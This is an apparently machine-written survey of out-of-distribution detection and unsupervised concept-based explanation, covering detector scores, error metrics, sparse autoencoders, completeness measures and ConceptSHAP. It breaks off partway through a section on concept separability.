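# Discovering concepts without labels to detect and explain out-of-distribution inputs, and testing whether people understand them

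## Out-of-distribution detection and the search for concepts

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. The task matters because a classifier can only output classes from a fixed list. A network that sorts chest X-rays into ten diagnoses will return one of the ten even when the input is an X-ray of an eleventh disease or a photograph of a dog. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person.

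Most detectors reduce an input to a single score, which does not show what was unusual about it. A low score might come from a badly adjusted scanner or from a disease missing from the training data, and a radiologist would want to respond differently to each. One line of research tries to identify what was unusual using concepts, which are recognisable properties such as stripes or the surface of the sea. Algorithms extract the concepts from the network's internal activity without anyone labelling them beforehand. Researchers then use the concepts to explain a detector's decisions or to build the detector itself.

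### Confidence far from the training data

A neural classifier ends by computing one number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{i} e^{f_i}},$$

and people usually read the largest of these as the classifier's confidence. The exponential makes that reading hazardous: with two classes, a lead of 5 in the logits already gives a probability of 0.993. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. (Their paper also gave the field its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).)

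Training doesn't correct this, because the objective only rewards features that separate the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained to tell trucks from cars. If a dog shares some of the features the network uses to recognize trucks, the network may label it a truck with high confidence, even though a dog looks nothing like either.

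*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, scaling an input by an ever larger factor $\alpha$ makes the probability of one class tend to 1 in almost every direction. ReLU networks are a common family of networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Once $\alpha$ is large enough, the scaled input stays in one region. The logits there change at different constant rates as $\alpha$ grows, so the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, which drives the probability of its class towards 1.

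The theorem applies less directly to images, because the fixed range of pixel values limits how far an image can be scaled. Hein and colleagues still found a milder version of the problem. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) later added an extra class whose logit outgrows the others far from the training data, which provably prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes.

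### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Softmax confidence is misleading in absolute terms, but Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that it still tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. A detector can exploit this difference, such as the gap between 0.95 and 0.80. It computes a score $S(x)$, by convention higher for more familiar inputs, and accepts the input as ID if $S(x) \geq \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a threshold. Otherwise, it flags the input as OOD. Engineers can set $\gamma$ without any OOD examples by picking the value that accepts, say, 95% of held-out ID inputs.

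Hendrycks and Gimpel's own score was simply the maximum softmax probability. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which works on the raw logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}.$$

Low energy indicates a familiar input, so the detector uses $-E(x)$ as its $S(x)$. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors on plant diseases, notes that softmax, unlike energy, normalises away the overall size of the logits. Adding 4 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 4. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and a house number whose softmax confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, barely distinguish them, while their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. Softmax confidence separates them less well because the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit.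 Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel.

Two further scores use features, the network's internal description of an input just before the final layer, instead of logits. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest class average, giving less weight to directions in which the training data vary a lot. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training example, which avoids the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud.

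Researchers usually report two figures for each score. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores as more in-distribution than a random OOD input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose twenty ID inputs have the scores 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 30, and five OOD inputs score 5, 8, 11.5, 14.5 and 20.5. There are 100 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. The ID input has the higher score in all 40 pairs that involve the two lowest OOD inputs, and in 19, 16 and 10 of the pairs that involve the other three. The total is 85, so the AUROC is 0.85. A threshold of 12 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is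 40%.

Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the house numbers, but its FPR95 was 78%. The two detectors would seem equally good by AUROC alone. The two metrics can also change by very different amounts. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 fell from 51% to 33%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

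No score is best in every case. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the older scores on two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, using images from outside those classes. Energy averaged an AUROC of 0.87 on a convolutional network but only 0.71 on a vision transformer. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.74 on the convolutional network and 0.89 on the transformer, and nearest neighbours averaged 0.87 on both.

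Li and colleagues think the problem is more basic than the choice of score, because logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits rather than whether the input is out-of-distribution. An ordinary ImageNet photograph with several objects produces plenty of uncertainty, and many out-of-distribution images produce none. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the logit-based scores they tried had an average FPR95 above 60%. The scores are still informative, since an AUROC near 0.9 is well above chance, but both a flag and its absence need interpreting.

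### What kind of difference

An input can be OOD in two ways that call for different responses. Under semantic shift, the content is new, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given a photo of a fox. Under covariate shift, the content is familiar but its appearance has changed, so the correct label is still one the classifier has learned. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training photos showed dogs on grass.

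Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Karmacharya and colleagues count it as OOD and test for it. Li and colleagues point out that people would usually rather have the classifier handle mild changes, and that designers deliberately build networks whose predictions stay stable under them. If a single score combines both kinds of shift, the user cannot choose whether to flag covariate shift.

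Statisticians also use the term "concept shift", where "concept" has a different sense from the one in concept-based explanation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in the labelling $p(y \mid x)$ while the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ stays fixed. For example, if a hospital revised its criteria for a diagnosis, the scans would look the same but some of the right answers would change, and a detector that examines only the scans could not detect the shift. Tamang and colleagues, however, use "concept shift" as another name for semantic shift.

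### Concepts as directions

Concept-based methods open the network at an intermediate layer. The numbers that the layer produces for an input are its activations, and one can treat them as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space that is meant to stand for one recognisable property. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, offer "stripe" and "oval face" as examples. The concept score is how strongly an input's activations point along the vector, which is their inner product:

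$$v_i(x) = \langle \phi(x), c_i \rangle,$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for the activations and $c_i$ for a concept vector of length 1. With activations $(2, 1, 0)$ and a concept vector $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the score is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. A convolutional layer produces a separate activation vector for each patch of the image, so Choi and colleagues compute a score per patch and, where they need one number per concept, keep the largest in absolute size.

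These methods assume that concepts are linear directions, which Choi and colleagues describe as a "common implicit assumption" of the field. The assumption makes scores quick to compute and easy to compare. But if a network encodes a property in a curved or conditional way, no single direction will capture it. A direction can also strongly affect the network's output without matching anything people have a word for.

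No choice of directions can separate an OOD input from an ID one if the network's activations do not distinguish them, because concept scores are computed from those activations. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, since nothing in training had required the network to separate them. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the same kind of activations, achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

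### Sparse autoencoders

Choi and colleagues learn far fewer concept vectors than the layer has dimensions. The detectors of 2026 rely on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have more features than the layer has dimensions. In an autoencoder, an encoder network $E$ turns an activation $a$ into a code, and a decoder network $D$ tries to rebuild $a$ from the code. Ordinary autoencoders compress the activation into a shorter code. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) explain in *Sparsity as a Key* that an SAE makes the code longer than the activation and requires most of its entries to be zero. Each entry gives the strength of one feature. In the usual design, the decoder holds one direction per feature and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. A decoder direction then corresponds roughly to a concept vector, and the feature's strength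 to a concept score.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the code. For a batch of $N$ activations,

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \left\| a^{(i)} - D(E(a^{(i)})) \right\|_2^2 + \lambda \left\| E(a^{(i)}) \right\|_1 \right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how hard the penalty pushes entries towards zero. The top-$k$ version drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. Oh and colleagues prefer it for detection because a penalty only keeps activity low on average. An unfamiliar input can still set off a faint response across many features at once, and that haze blurs the contrast with ID inputs.

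Researchers hope that each feature will respond to only one property. The loss does not require this. It rewards accurate reconstruction from a small number of parts, and the hope is that using recognisable parts will keep that number small. Oh and colleagues found suggestive structure in the features. When their vision transformer labelled foreign plant photographs "plant pot", the photographs partly activated the features typical of plant pots and barely activated those of rosehip, an unrelated class, so the wrong label could be traced to the plant-pot features.

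An SAE trained on ID data has a dictionary of ID features, however, and top-$k$ will describe any input with $k$ of them, whether or not they fit. A new property has no entry in the dictionary, so it can show up only through familiar features that are weak or oddly combined. *COSTARR* (2025) discusses a related "familiarity hypothesis" about logit-based detectors, which holds that they reject unknown inputs for lacking familiar features and fail on inputs that contain unexpected ones. The way SAE detectors are built gives some reason to expect the same weakness, but this would have to be tested.

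### Where the vocabulary comes from

A set of concepts, or vocabulary, can come from people, from a language model, or from the network's own activations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) uses concepts chosen by people. It trains separate networks to recognise a traffic sign's type, colour and shape, and rejects any input that breaks a hand-written rule such as "a stop sign is a red octagon". *COOD* (Liu, Nian and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to list concepts related to each known label and takes contrasting concepts from the dictionary database WordNet. It then compares each image with both lists using CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

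These two routes produce concepts that already have names, but a given classifier or detector may not depend on those concepts, and any concept that the people or the language model did not list is missing. Discovery from activations instead takes directions from the network under study, and someone must then work out what each one means. Karmacharya and colleagues use a vision-language model, GPT-5.5, for this. It receives the 25 training images that most strongly activate a feature and writes a short label for what they share. *COOD* also uses a language model, but GPT-5.5 only names features that training has already fixed, so a poor name does not change the feature or the detector's score.

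Researchers call such discovery "unsupervised", meaning only that no human has annotated the data with concepts, for example by marking which images contain stripes. The methods still rely on other supervision. The classifier of Choi and colleagues learned from class labels, and their method needs an auxiliary set of OOD images, which have no class labels but which someone has chosen as examples of the unfamiliar. It also uses the detector's outputs, since it looks for concepts that preserve the detector's performance and keep accepted and flagged inputs apart. Karmacharya and colleagues train their SAEs on ID activations alone, with no labels in the loss, but they need class labels afterwards to compute each class's average feature activations, which they compare with those of a new input.

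## Concept sets that are sufficient for a classifier's predictions

Researchers first developed concept discovery to explain classifiers, and the methods for detectors build on that work. A list of recognisable concepts can look convincing but omit much of what a classifier uses. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed testing for such gaps by giving the classifier only the concept scores and measuring how much of its accuracy remains. This measure is the concept set's classification completeness. They also used completeness as a training objective, so that the search favours sufficient sets.

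### Clustering pieces of images

The main method they wanted to improve on was ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE explains one class at a time. It takes about 50 images of the class and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture everything from textures to whole objects. It resizes each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer. It groups segments with similar activations using k-means clustering and discards those that fit their cluster badly. ACE treats each remaining cluster as a concept.

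ACE ranks the concepts with an existing measure, TCAV. TCAV is the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the concept. For basketball images, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

None of ACE's steps ensures that the concepts are jointly sufficient for the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues tested sufficiency afterwards and found that the five top-ranked concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. But ACE does not use that result to choose better concepts, and removing outliers may discard segments the network relies on. TCAV also scores each concept separately and measures only the effect of a small change, so it can miss concepts that matter only in combination.

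### Measuring completeness

Yeh and colleagues split the trained network at an intermediate layer. The first part turns an input into activations, and the second part, $h$, turns activations into class probabilities. One layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, has 49 patches with 512 activations each. The procedure then has four steps:

1. For each patch, compute the score of each of the $m$ concepts. Set scores below a threshold $\beta$ to zero, since a low score shows only that the concept is absent, and scale the patch's $m$ scores to unit length.
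2. Collect the scores of all patches into one long vector $v(x)$.
3. Use a small network $g$ to turn $v(x)$ back into activations of the original size.
4. Run the unchanged second part $h$ on these activations and read off the predicted class.

With ten concepts, $g$ receives 490 numbers in place of the layer's 25,088. Only $g$ needs training. Yeh and colleagues could have trained a new classifier on the concept scores, but keeping $h$ ties the measure to the model they want to explain and takes much less computation.

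The completeness of the concept set is

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $A_{\text{full}}$ is the original classifier's accuracy on validation data, $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy that any $g$ can achieve from the concept scores, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a classifier of 50 equally common animals has an accuracy of 0.90, which falls to 0.79 when it has only the concept scores. Chance is 0.02, so completeness is $0.77/0.88 = 0.875$. With two classes, chance would be 0.5 and the same fall would give $0.29/0.40 = 0.725$.

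Yeh and colleagues illustrate the measure with a model that takes $m$ independent coin flips and outputs whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can still only guess the output, so any $m-1$ of the concepts together have a completeness of 0, while all $m$ have a completeness of 1. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer called the example pathological because a subset of concepts usually carries partial information.

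Another reviewer pointed out that the method depends heavily on the user's choice of architecture for $g$, number of concepts, threshold and layer. Yeh and colleagues recommended starting near the output and moving back to a layer the "user is happy with", which the reviewer found too subjective. In a revised version of the paper, one layer gave concepts such as heads on animal photographs, and an earlier layer gave smaller ones such as eyes and fur. The number of concepts matters too, because without a threshold, as many independent vectors as the layer has dimensions would preserve everything. High completeness is therefore informative only for a small set, and two scores are comparable only if these settings match.

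The formula also compares accuracies rather than individual predictions. If the original classifier and the concept-limited one each classify 90% of the images correctly, completeness is 1. They could still disagree on 20% of the images if they misclassify different ones.

### Training the concept vectors

Accuracy changes in jumps, which gradient descent cannot follow. Training therefore maximises the log probability of the correct label $y$, adjusting the concept vectors and $g$ together:

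$$\max_{c_1, \dots, c_m,\, g} \; \log h_y\big(g(v(x))\big) + R(c).$$

The first term rewards completeness, but $g$ can compensate for many changes to the vectors, so completeness alone does not fix their directions. The regulariser $R$ favours directions that people might be able to interpret:

$$R(c) = \frac{\lambda_1}{mK} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{x_t \in T_k} \langle \phi(x_t), c_k \rangle \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} \langle c_j, c_k \rangle.$$

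Here $T_k$ contains the $K$ training patches closest to concept $k$, and $K$ is half the average number of images per class. The first part pulls each concept vector towards its nearest patches. People learn what a concept means by looking at these patches, so the patches should resemble each other. The activations and concept vectors have length 1, so if two patches each have an inner product of 0.9 with the same concept vector, their inner product with each other is at least 0.62. The network therefore represents the two patches similarly, though they may not look similar to a person.

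The second part penalises overlap between concepts, averaged over all pairs, so a few duplicates add very little to it. With 70 concepts, one pair of identical vectors adds about 0.0004. Yeh and colleagues got duplicates when they trained 70 concepts on animal photographs. After they removed vectors whose inner product with another exceeded 0.95, 53 remained.

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much completeness to give up for interpretability. Yeh and colleagues advise making them as large as possible while completeness stays high, usually above 0.95.

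### Dividing the credit among concepts

Completeness belongs to the whole set. To score individual concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Their version, ConceptSHAP, gives concept $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!} \big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big],$$

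where $C$ is the full concept set. In other words, add the concepts one at a time, note how much completeness rises when concept $i$ joins, and average over every possible order. With two coin flips, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each gets 0.5.

The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to the completeness of the whole set, interchangeable concepts get equal scores, and a concept that never adds to completeness gets zero. Fourth, if a completeness measure is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's score is the same weighted sum of its scores under those two. Because of this last condition, Yeh and colleagues can calculate ConceptSHAP for each class and average the results to get the overall score.

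A concept can get a low score even if the classifier uses it heavily. If either of two identical concepts would give a completeness of 0.8 alone, each gets a score of 0.4. Calculating the scores exactly requires the completeness of every subset of concepts, and 53 concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the scores by regression.

### When principal component analysis is enough

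Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $m$ perpendicular directions that allow the most accurate linear reconstruction of a set of activations. It needs no classifier and no labels, so it is natural to ask whether the completeness objective adds anything. Yeh and colleagues' 2019 preprint proves that the first $m$ principal components are the best possible concept vectors under the following conditions:

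- The second part of the network, $h$, preserves distances.
- The classifier gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1 on every validation example.
- The input is a single patch, the concept scores are plain inner products, and $g$ is linear.
- Squared error replaces accuracy in the completeness formula, and there is no regulariser.

PCA minimises the error in the reconstructed activations. If $h$ preserves distances, the error in the output equals this reconstruction error. If the original output is also the correct label, the PCA directions therefore best predict the labels.

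Yeh and colleagues call these assumptions "extremely stringent". Under the first two, $h$ gives all images of a class the same output and cannot shrink the distances between their activations, so those activations would have to be identical. In a real network, $h$ removes some differences and amplifies others, so a direction along which activations vary little can still determine the prediction.

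### Tests on shapes, animals and film reviews

The clearest test used images for which Yeh and colleagues knew the right concepts. Each of 15 shapes appeared in an image with probability one half, in a random colour and position. The network had to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. One label, for example, was "yes" when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. The network reached an accuracy of 0.999, so it must have represented the five shapes in some form.

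Each method then had to find five concepts. Yeh and colleagues matched the discovered vectors to the five shapes and measured how accurately each one indicated whether its shape was present:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.98 |
| PCA | 0.876 |
| K-means | 0.864 |
| ACE | 0.741 |

Always guessing "present" would score about 0.5. The other methods sometimes found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept or picked up a shape that had no effect on the labels. In a small user study, participants also identified all five shapes from the new method's examples. But the test favours the completeness objective, because the labels depended on the same shapes that counted as correct and the number of concepts was set correctly in advance.

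The second experiment used a classifier that identified 50 kinds of animals with an accuracy of 0.9. The method's concepts were more complete than those of the other methods, and much more complete than those it found without the completeness term in its objective. Because the method learns one set of concepts for all classes, different animals could share concepts. A grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which suggests that the classifier relied partly on the background. If so, it could misclassify a rabbit photographed on snow.

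The third experiment applied the method to a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, also with an accuracy of 0.9. The patches were runs of ten words. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, so accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, if chance is 0.5. The phrases that matched two of the concepts were negative, and those that matched the other two were mostly positive. With only two classes, though, a few concepts that track overall sentiment can be nearly complete without showing how the network handles sarcasm, for example.

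Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the concepts influence predictions. They appended five phrases typical of one concept to every test review and recorded the average prediction, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Without added phrases, the average was 0.516. The two negative concepts lowered it to 0.103 and 0.364, and the two positive ones raised it to 0.594 and 0.678. With five random sentences appended as a control, the average was 0.498. The preprint lacked this control, which a NeurIPS reviewer had asked for.

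The milder negative concept had a higher ConceptSHAP score (0.306) than the concept with the strongest effect (0.280). Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the stronger one misses. But the difference is small, and the scores are probably rough, since all four add up to 0.90 rather than the required 0.97.

### Subspaces instead of single directions

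A property such as "dog's head" varies a lot between images, and one direction may not cover that variation. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore represents each concept as a subspace, meaning all the combinations of several directions. It groups patches whose activations it can rebuild from one another, then runs PCA within each group to find the directions that span it. Everything perpendicular to all the concepts goes into a residual subspace.

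They work at the last hidden layer, where only averaging over patches and a linear classifier remain. The logit of a class is then $\langle \phi, w \rangle + b$, where $\phi$ is the averaged activation vector, $w$ holds the class's weights and $b$ is a constant. Splitting $\phi$ into one part $\phi^l$ per subspace splits the logit as well:

$$\langle \phi, w \rangle = \sum_l \langle \phi^l, w \rangle.$$

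Each term is one concept's contribution, and the terms add up exactly to the logit minus $b$. Unlike Yeh's, this guarantee covers individual predictions and needs no extra network $g$. But the sum is exact only because the residual counts as one of the terms, so it would be exact even if the named concepts contributed almost nothing.

Vielhaben and colleagues therefore add a completeness score for each class, $\eta = 1 - \|w^{\perp}\|^2 / \|w\|^2$, where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of the class's weight vector $w$ that lies in the residual. If $w$ has length 5 and $w^{\perp}$ has length 3, completeness is $1 - 9/25 = 0.64$. Unlike Yeh's completeness, this score depends only on the weights, so a direction can strongly affect it even if the activations hardly vary along that direction.

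The method assumes that the rest of the network is linear and that a vector can be divided among the subspaces in only one way. To ensure the latter, Vielhaben and colleagues require that no two subspaces share a direction, but the subspaces must be linearly independent as a whole. For example, three different lines in a plane share no direction, yet a vector in that plane can be divided among them in many ways.

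On ten ImageNet classes, the method needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. The shorter list is easier to read, but each concept had 44.2 dimensions on average, so the 4.8 concepts used roughly 210 dimensions, more than PCA did. Subspaces with many dimensions can also be hard to interpret. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) found that people had trouble telling the concepts of a class apart.

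Forcing the subspaces to be perpendicular did not help. One broad concept then accounted for most of the prediction, and a dog's head and its fur were no longer separate concepts. Related properties may have overlapping representations, which is a reason not to set Yeh's overlap penalty too high.

### Guarantees from reconstruction error

Many discovery methods, including sparse autoencoders, optimise reconstruction rather than completeness. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, show when that is enough. They treat each method as an autoencoder, with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, whose code consists of concept scores or other concept representations. They then compare three errors, each a root mean square over a distribution of inputs:

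- The reconstruction error (RE) is the difference between the original and the rebuilt activations.
- The fidelity error (FE) is the difference between the model's original outputs and its outputs from the rebuilt activations.
- The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest error with which any function at all could recover the original outputs from the concept representations.

If $h$ never magnifies a difference between activations by more than a factor $L$, then

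$$\text{MCE} \leq \text{FE} \leq L \cdot \text{RE}.$$

The first inequality holds because decoding and then running $h$ is one of the functions that MCE ranges over. The second follows from the definition of $L$. If $L = 2$ and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the average difference between the outputs is at most 0.2. Unlike Yeh's completeness, MCE compares the concepts with the model's own outputs rather than the true labels, and doesn't require the original $h$.

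A second guarantee concerns the contributions of individual concepts. If $D$ and $h$ are both linear apart from a constant, three common ways of calculating contributions give the same result, and the contributions plus a baseline add up exactly to the output from the rebuilt activations. This sum differs from the original output only by the fidelity error. When reconstruction is perfect, the sum equals the original output, as in the work of Vielhaben and colleagues. For smooth nonlinear models, Kůr and colleagues add a term that grows with the curvature of the decoder and $h$ combined.

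The bounds were tested on an ImageNet classifier with five discovery methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound, so the bound is loose but usable. The gap arose mostly because the reconstruction errors lay in directions that have little effect on the output. With a nonlinear decoder, the bound on contributions was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it has little practical use.

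Neither guarantee makes the concepts meaningful to people, as Kůr and colleagues acknowledge. Both also apply only to the distribution used to measure the errors. A decoder with low reconstruction error on ID images may still reconstruct the activations of OOD images badly. Yeh's completeness has a further limitation for OOD detection because it measures accuracy, which depends only on which logit is largest. A concept set could preserve every predicted class and still lose the overall size of the logits, which the energy score uses.

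## An objective for concepts that explain a detector

Suppose a network gives an image the logits 8, 2 and 1, but the activations rebuilt from the concept scores give 5, 2 and 1. The predicted class stays the same, so classification completeness does not change. But the negative energy falls from 8.00 to 5.07, so a detector with a threshold of 6 would now flag an image it had accepted.

Choi and colleagues therefore learn one concept set for a classifier and its detector together. They start from Yeh's objective and add three terms. Two keep the detector's scores and the network's activations close to the originals, and the third separates the concept scores of accepted and flagged inputs. A method that explains the predicted class may not show what the detector responds to, and heatmaps of important pixels can look much the same for ID and OOD inputs, so they decided against running an existing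 explanation method on each kind of input separately and comparing the results.

### Two parallel pipelines

Like Yeh's method, this one splits the classifier at an intermediate layer into a first part, $\phi$, and a second part, $h$. Every input goes through two pipelines, which Choi and colleagues call the "canonical world" and the "concept world".

In the original pipeline, the classifier outputs $h(\phi(x))$, and the detector computes a score $S(x)$ from the same network and accepts the input if $S(x) \geq \gamma$. As in Yeh's test of completeness, the concept pipeline first uses a small network $g$ to rebuild the activations from the concept scores $v(x)$ of all patches, so that $\hat\phi(x) = g(v(x))$, and then passes them through the unchanged $h$ to get class probabilities. The detector applies its scoring rule to this altered network to compute a new score, $S^{\text{con}}(x)$, and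 compares it with the same threshold $\gamma$.

Both pipelines share $\phi$, $h$, the scoring rule and the threshold. If their outputs differ, the concept scores must have lost information or $g$ must have failed to recover it. In the experiments, Inception-V3, a standard image classifier, was split into $\phi$ and $h$ just before its last pooling layer. The experiments used 100 concepts, and $g$ had one hidden layer of 500 units.

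Choi and colleagues call the detector a black box because their method does not depend on how it calculates its score. They could apply the method to softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance without redesigning it. But the method needs full access to the classifier, and training has to pass gradients from the score back through $h$ and $g$, so a detector that returned only "accept" or "flag" would not provide enough information. The detector must also use activations from the split layer or later, since the concept pipeline leaves everything before that layer unchanged.

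### Detection completeness

Detection completeness adapts Yeh's formula by putting AUROC in place of accuracy:

$$\eta_{\text{det}} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

Here $\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}}$ is the original detector's AUROC, $\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}}$ is the highest AUROC that any $g$ can achieve in the concept pipeline, and 0.5 is chance. If $\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}}$ is 0.90 and $\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}}$ is 0.86, detection completeness is $0.36/0.40 = 0.90$, which means the concepts preserve 90% of the detector's advantage over guessing.

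Completeness can exceed 1 because the definition picks the $g$ with the highest AUROC, even if another $g$ copies the detector more closely, and because rebuilding may remove variation that had caused the detector to make errors. If the AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.92 after rebuilding, completeness would be $0.42/0.40 = 1.05$. The measure is also unstable for weak detectors, because the denominator is tiny. If the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.54, completeness would be 2.

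The two pipelines can make different decisions even when completeness is exactly 1, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank ID inputs against OOD ones. Suppose two ID images, A and B, score 1 and 3, and two OOD images score 0 and 2. The ID image scores higher in three of the four ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If rebuilding swaps the scores of A and B, the AUROC is still 0.75, but with a threshold of 2.5 the original detector accepts only B and the rebuilt one accepts only A.

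A uniform shift causes a different problem. If rebuilding lowered every score by 3, all the pairs would keep their order, but the fixed threshold would reject many more inputs. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) shows how little AUROC constrains behaviour at a threshold. It simulates nine detectors in groups of three, and the detectors in each group have the same AUROC to four decimal places. One detector had an AUROC above 0.95, yet its scores were so close together that a slightly misplaced threshold would either flag many ID inputs or miss a large share of the OOD ones.

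The freedom to choose $g$ raises a further doubt about Yeh's measure, which Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They compared two sets of concepts for an image classifier: the weight vectors of its final layer, which by construction explain that layer perfectly, and random directions. The rebuilt classifier predicted the same class as the original for 97.6% of images with the random directions, but for only 9% with the weight vectors. The network that rebuilt the activations had about a million adjustable parameters, so the network, rather than the concepts, could account for much of the measured score.

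Their check covered only a classifier's outputs, but detection completeness uses the same kind of network and may share the weakness. A high value shows that some network can recover the detector's performance from the concept scores. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the step from concepts to output should instead be as simple as possible, because it stands in for the reasoning a person must do when reading the explanation.

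### Concept separability

Detection completeness could be high even if the concept scores of accepted and flagged inputs looked almost alike, since $g$ can use differences too subtle for a person to notice. Choi and colleagues therefore also measure how far apart the two groups are. They represent each input by a vector with one number per concept, the score with the largest absolute value over all patches. Let $V_{\text{in}}$ contain the vectors for accepted inputs and $V_{\text{out}}$ those for flagged inputs, with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$.

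The within-group scatter $S_w$ describes how widely the vectors spread around the mean of their own group. The between-group scatter $S_b$ describes how far apart the two means are:

$$S_w = \sum_{v \in V_{\text{in}}} (v - \mu_{\text{in}})(v - \mu_{\text{in}})^T + \sum_{v \in V_{\text{out}}} (v - \mu_{\text{out}})(v - \mu_{\text{out}})^T,$$

$$S_b = (\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}})(\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}})^T.$$

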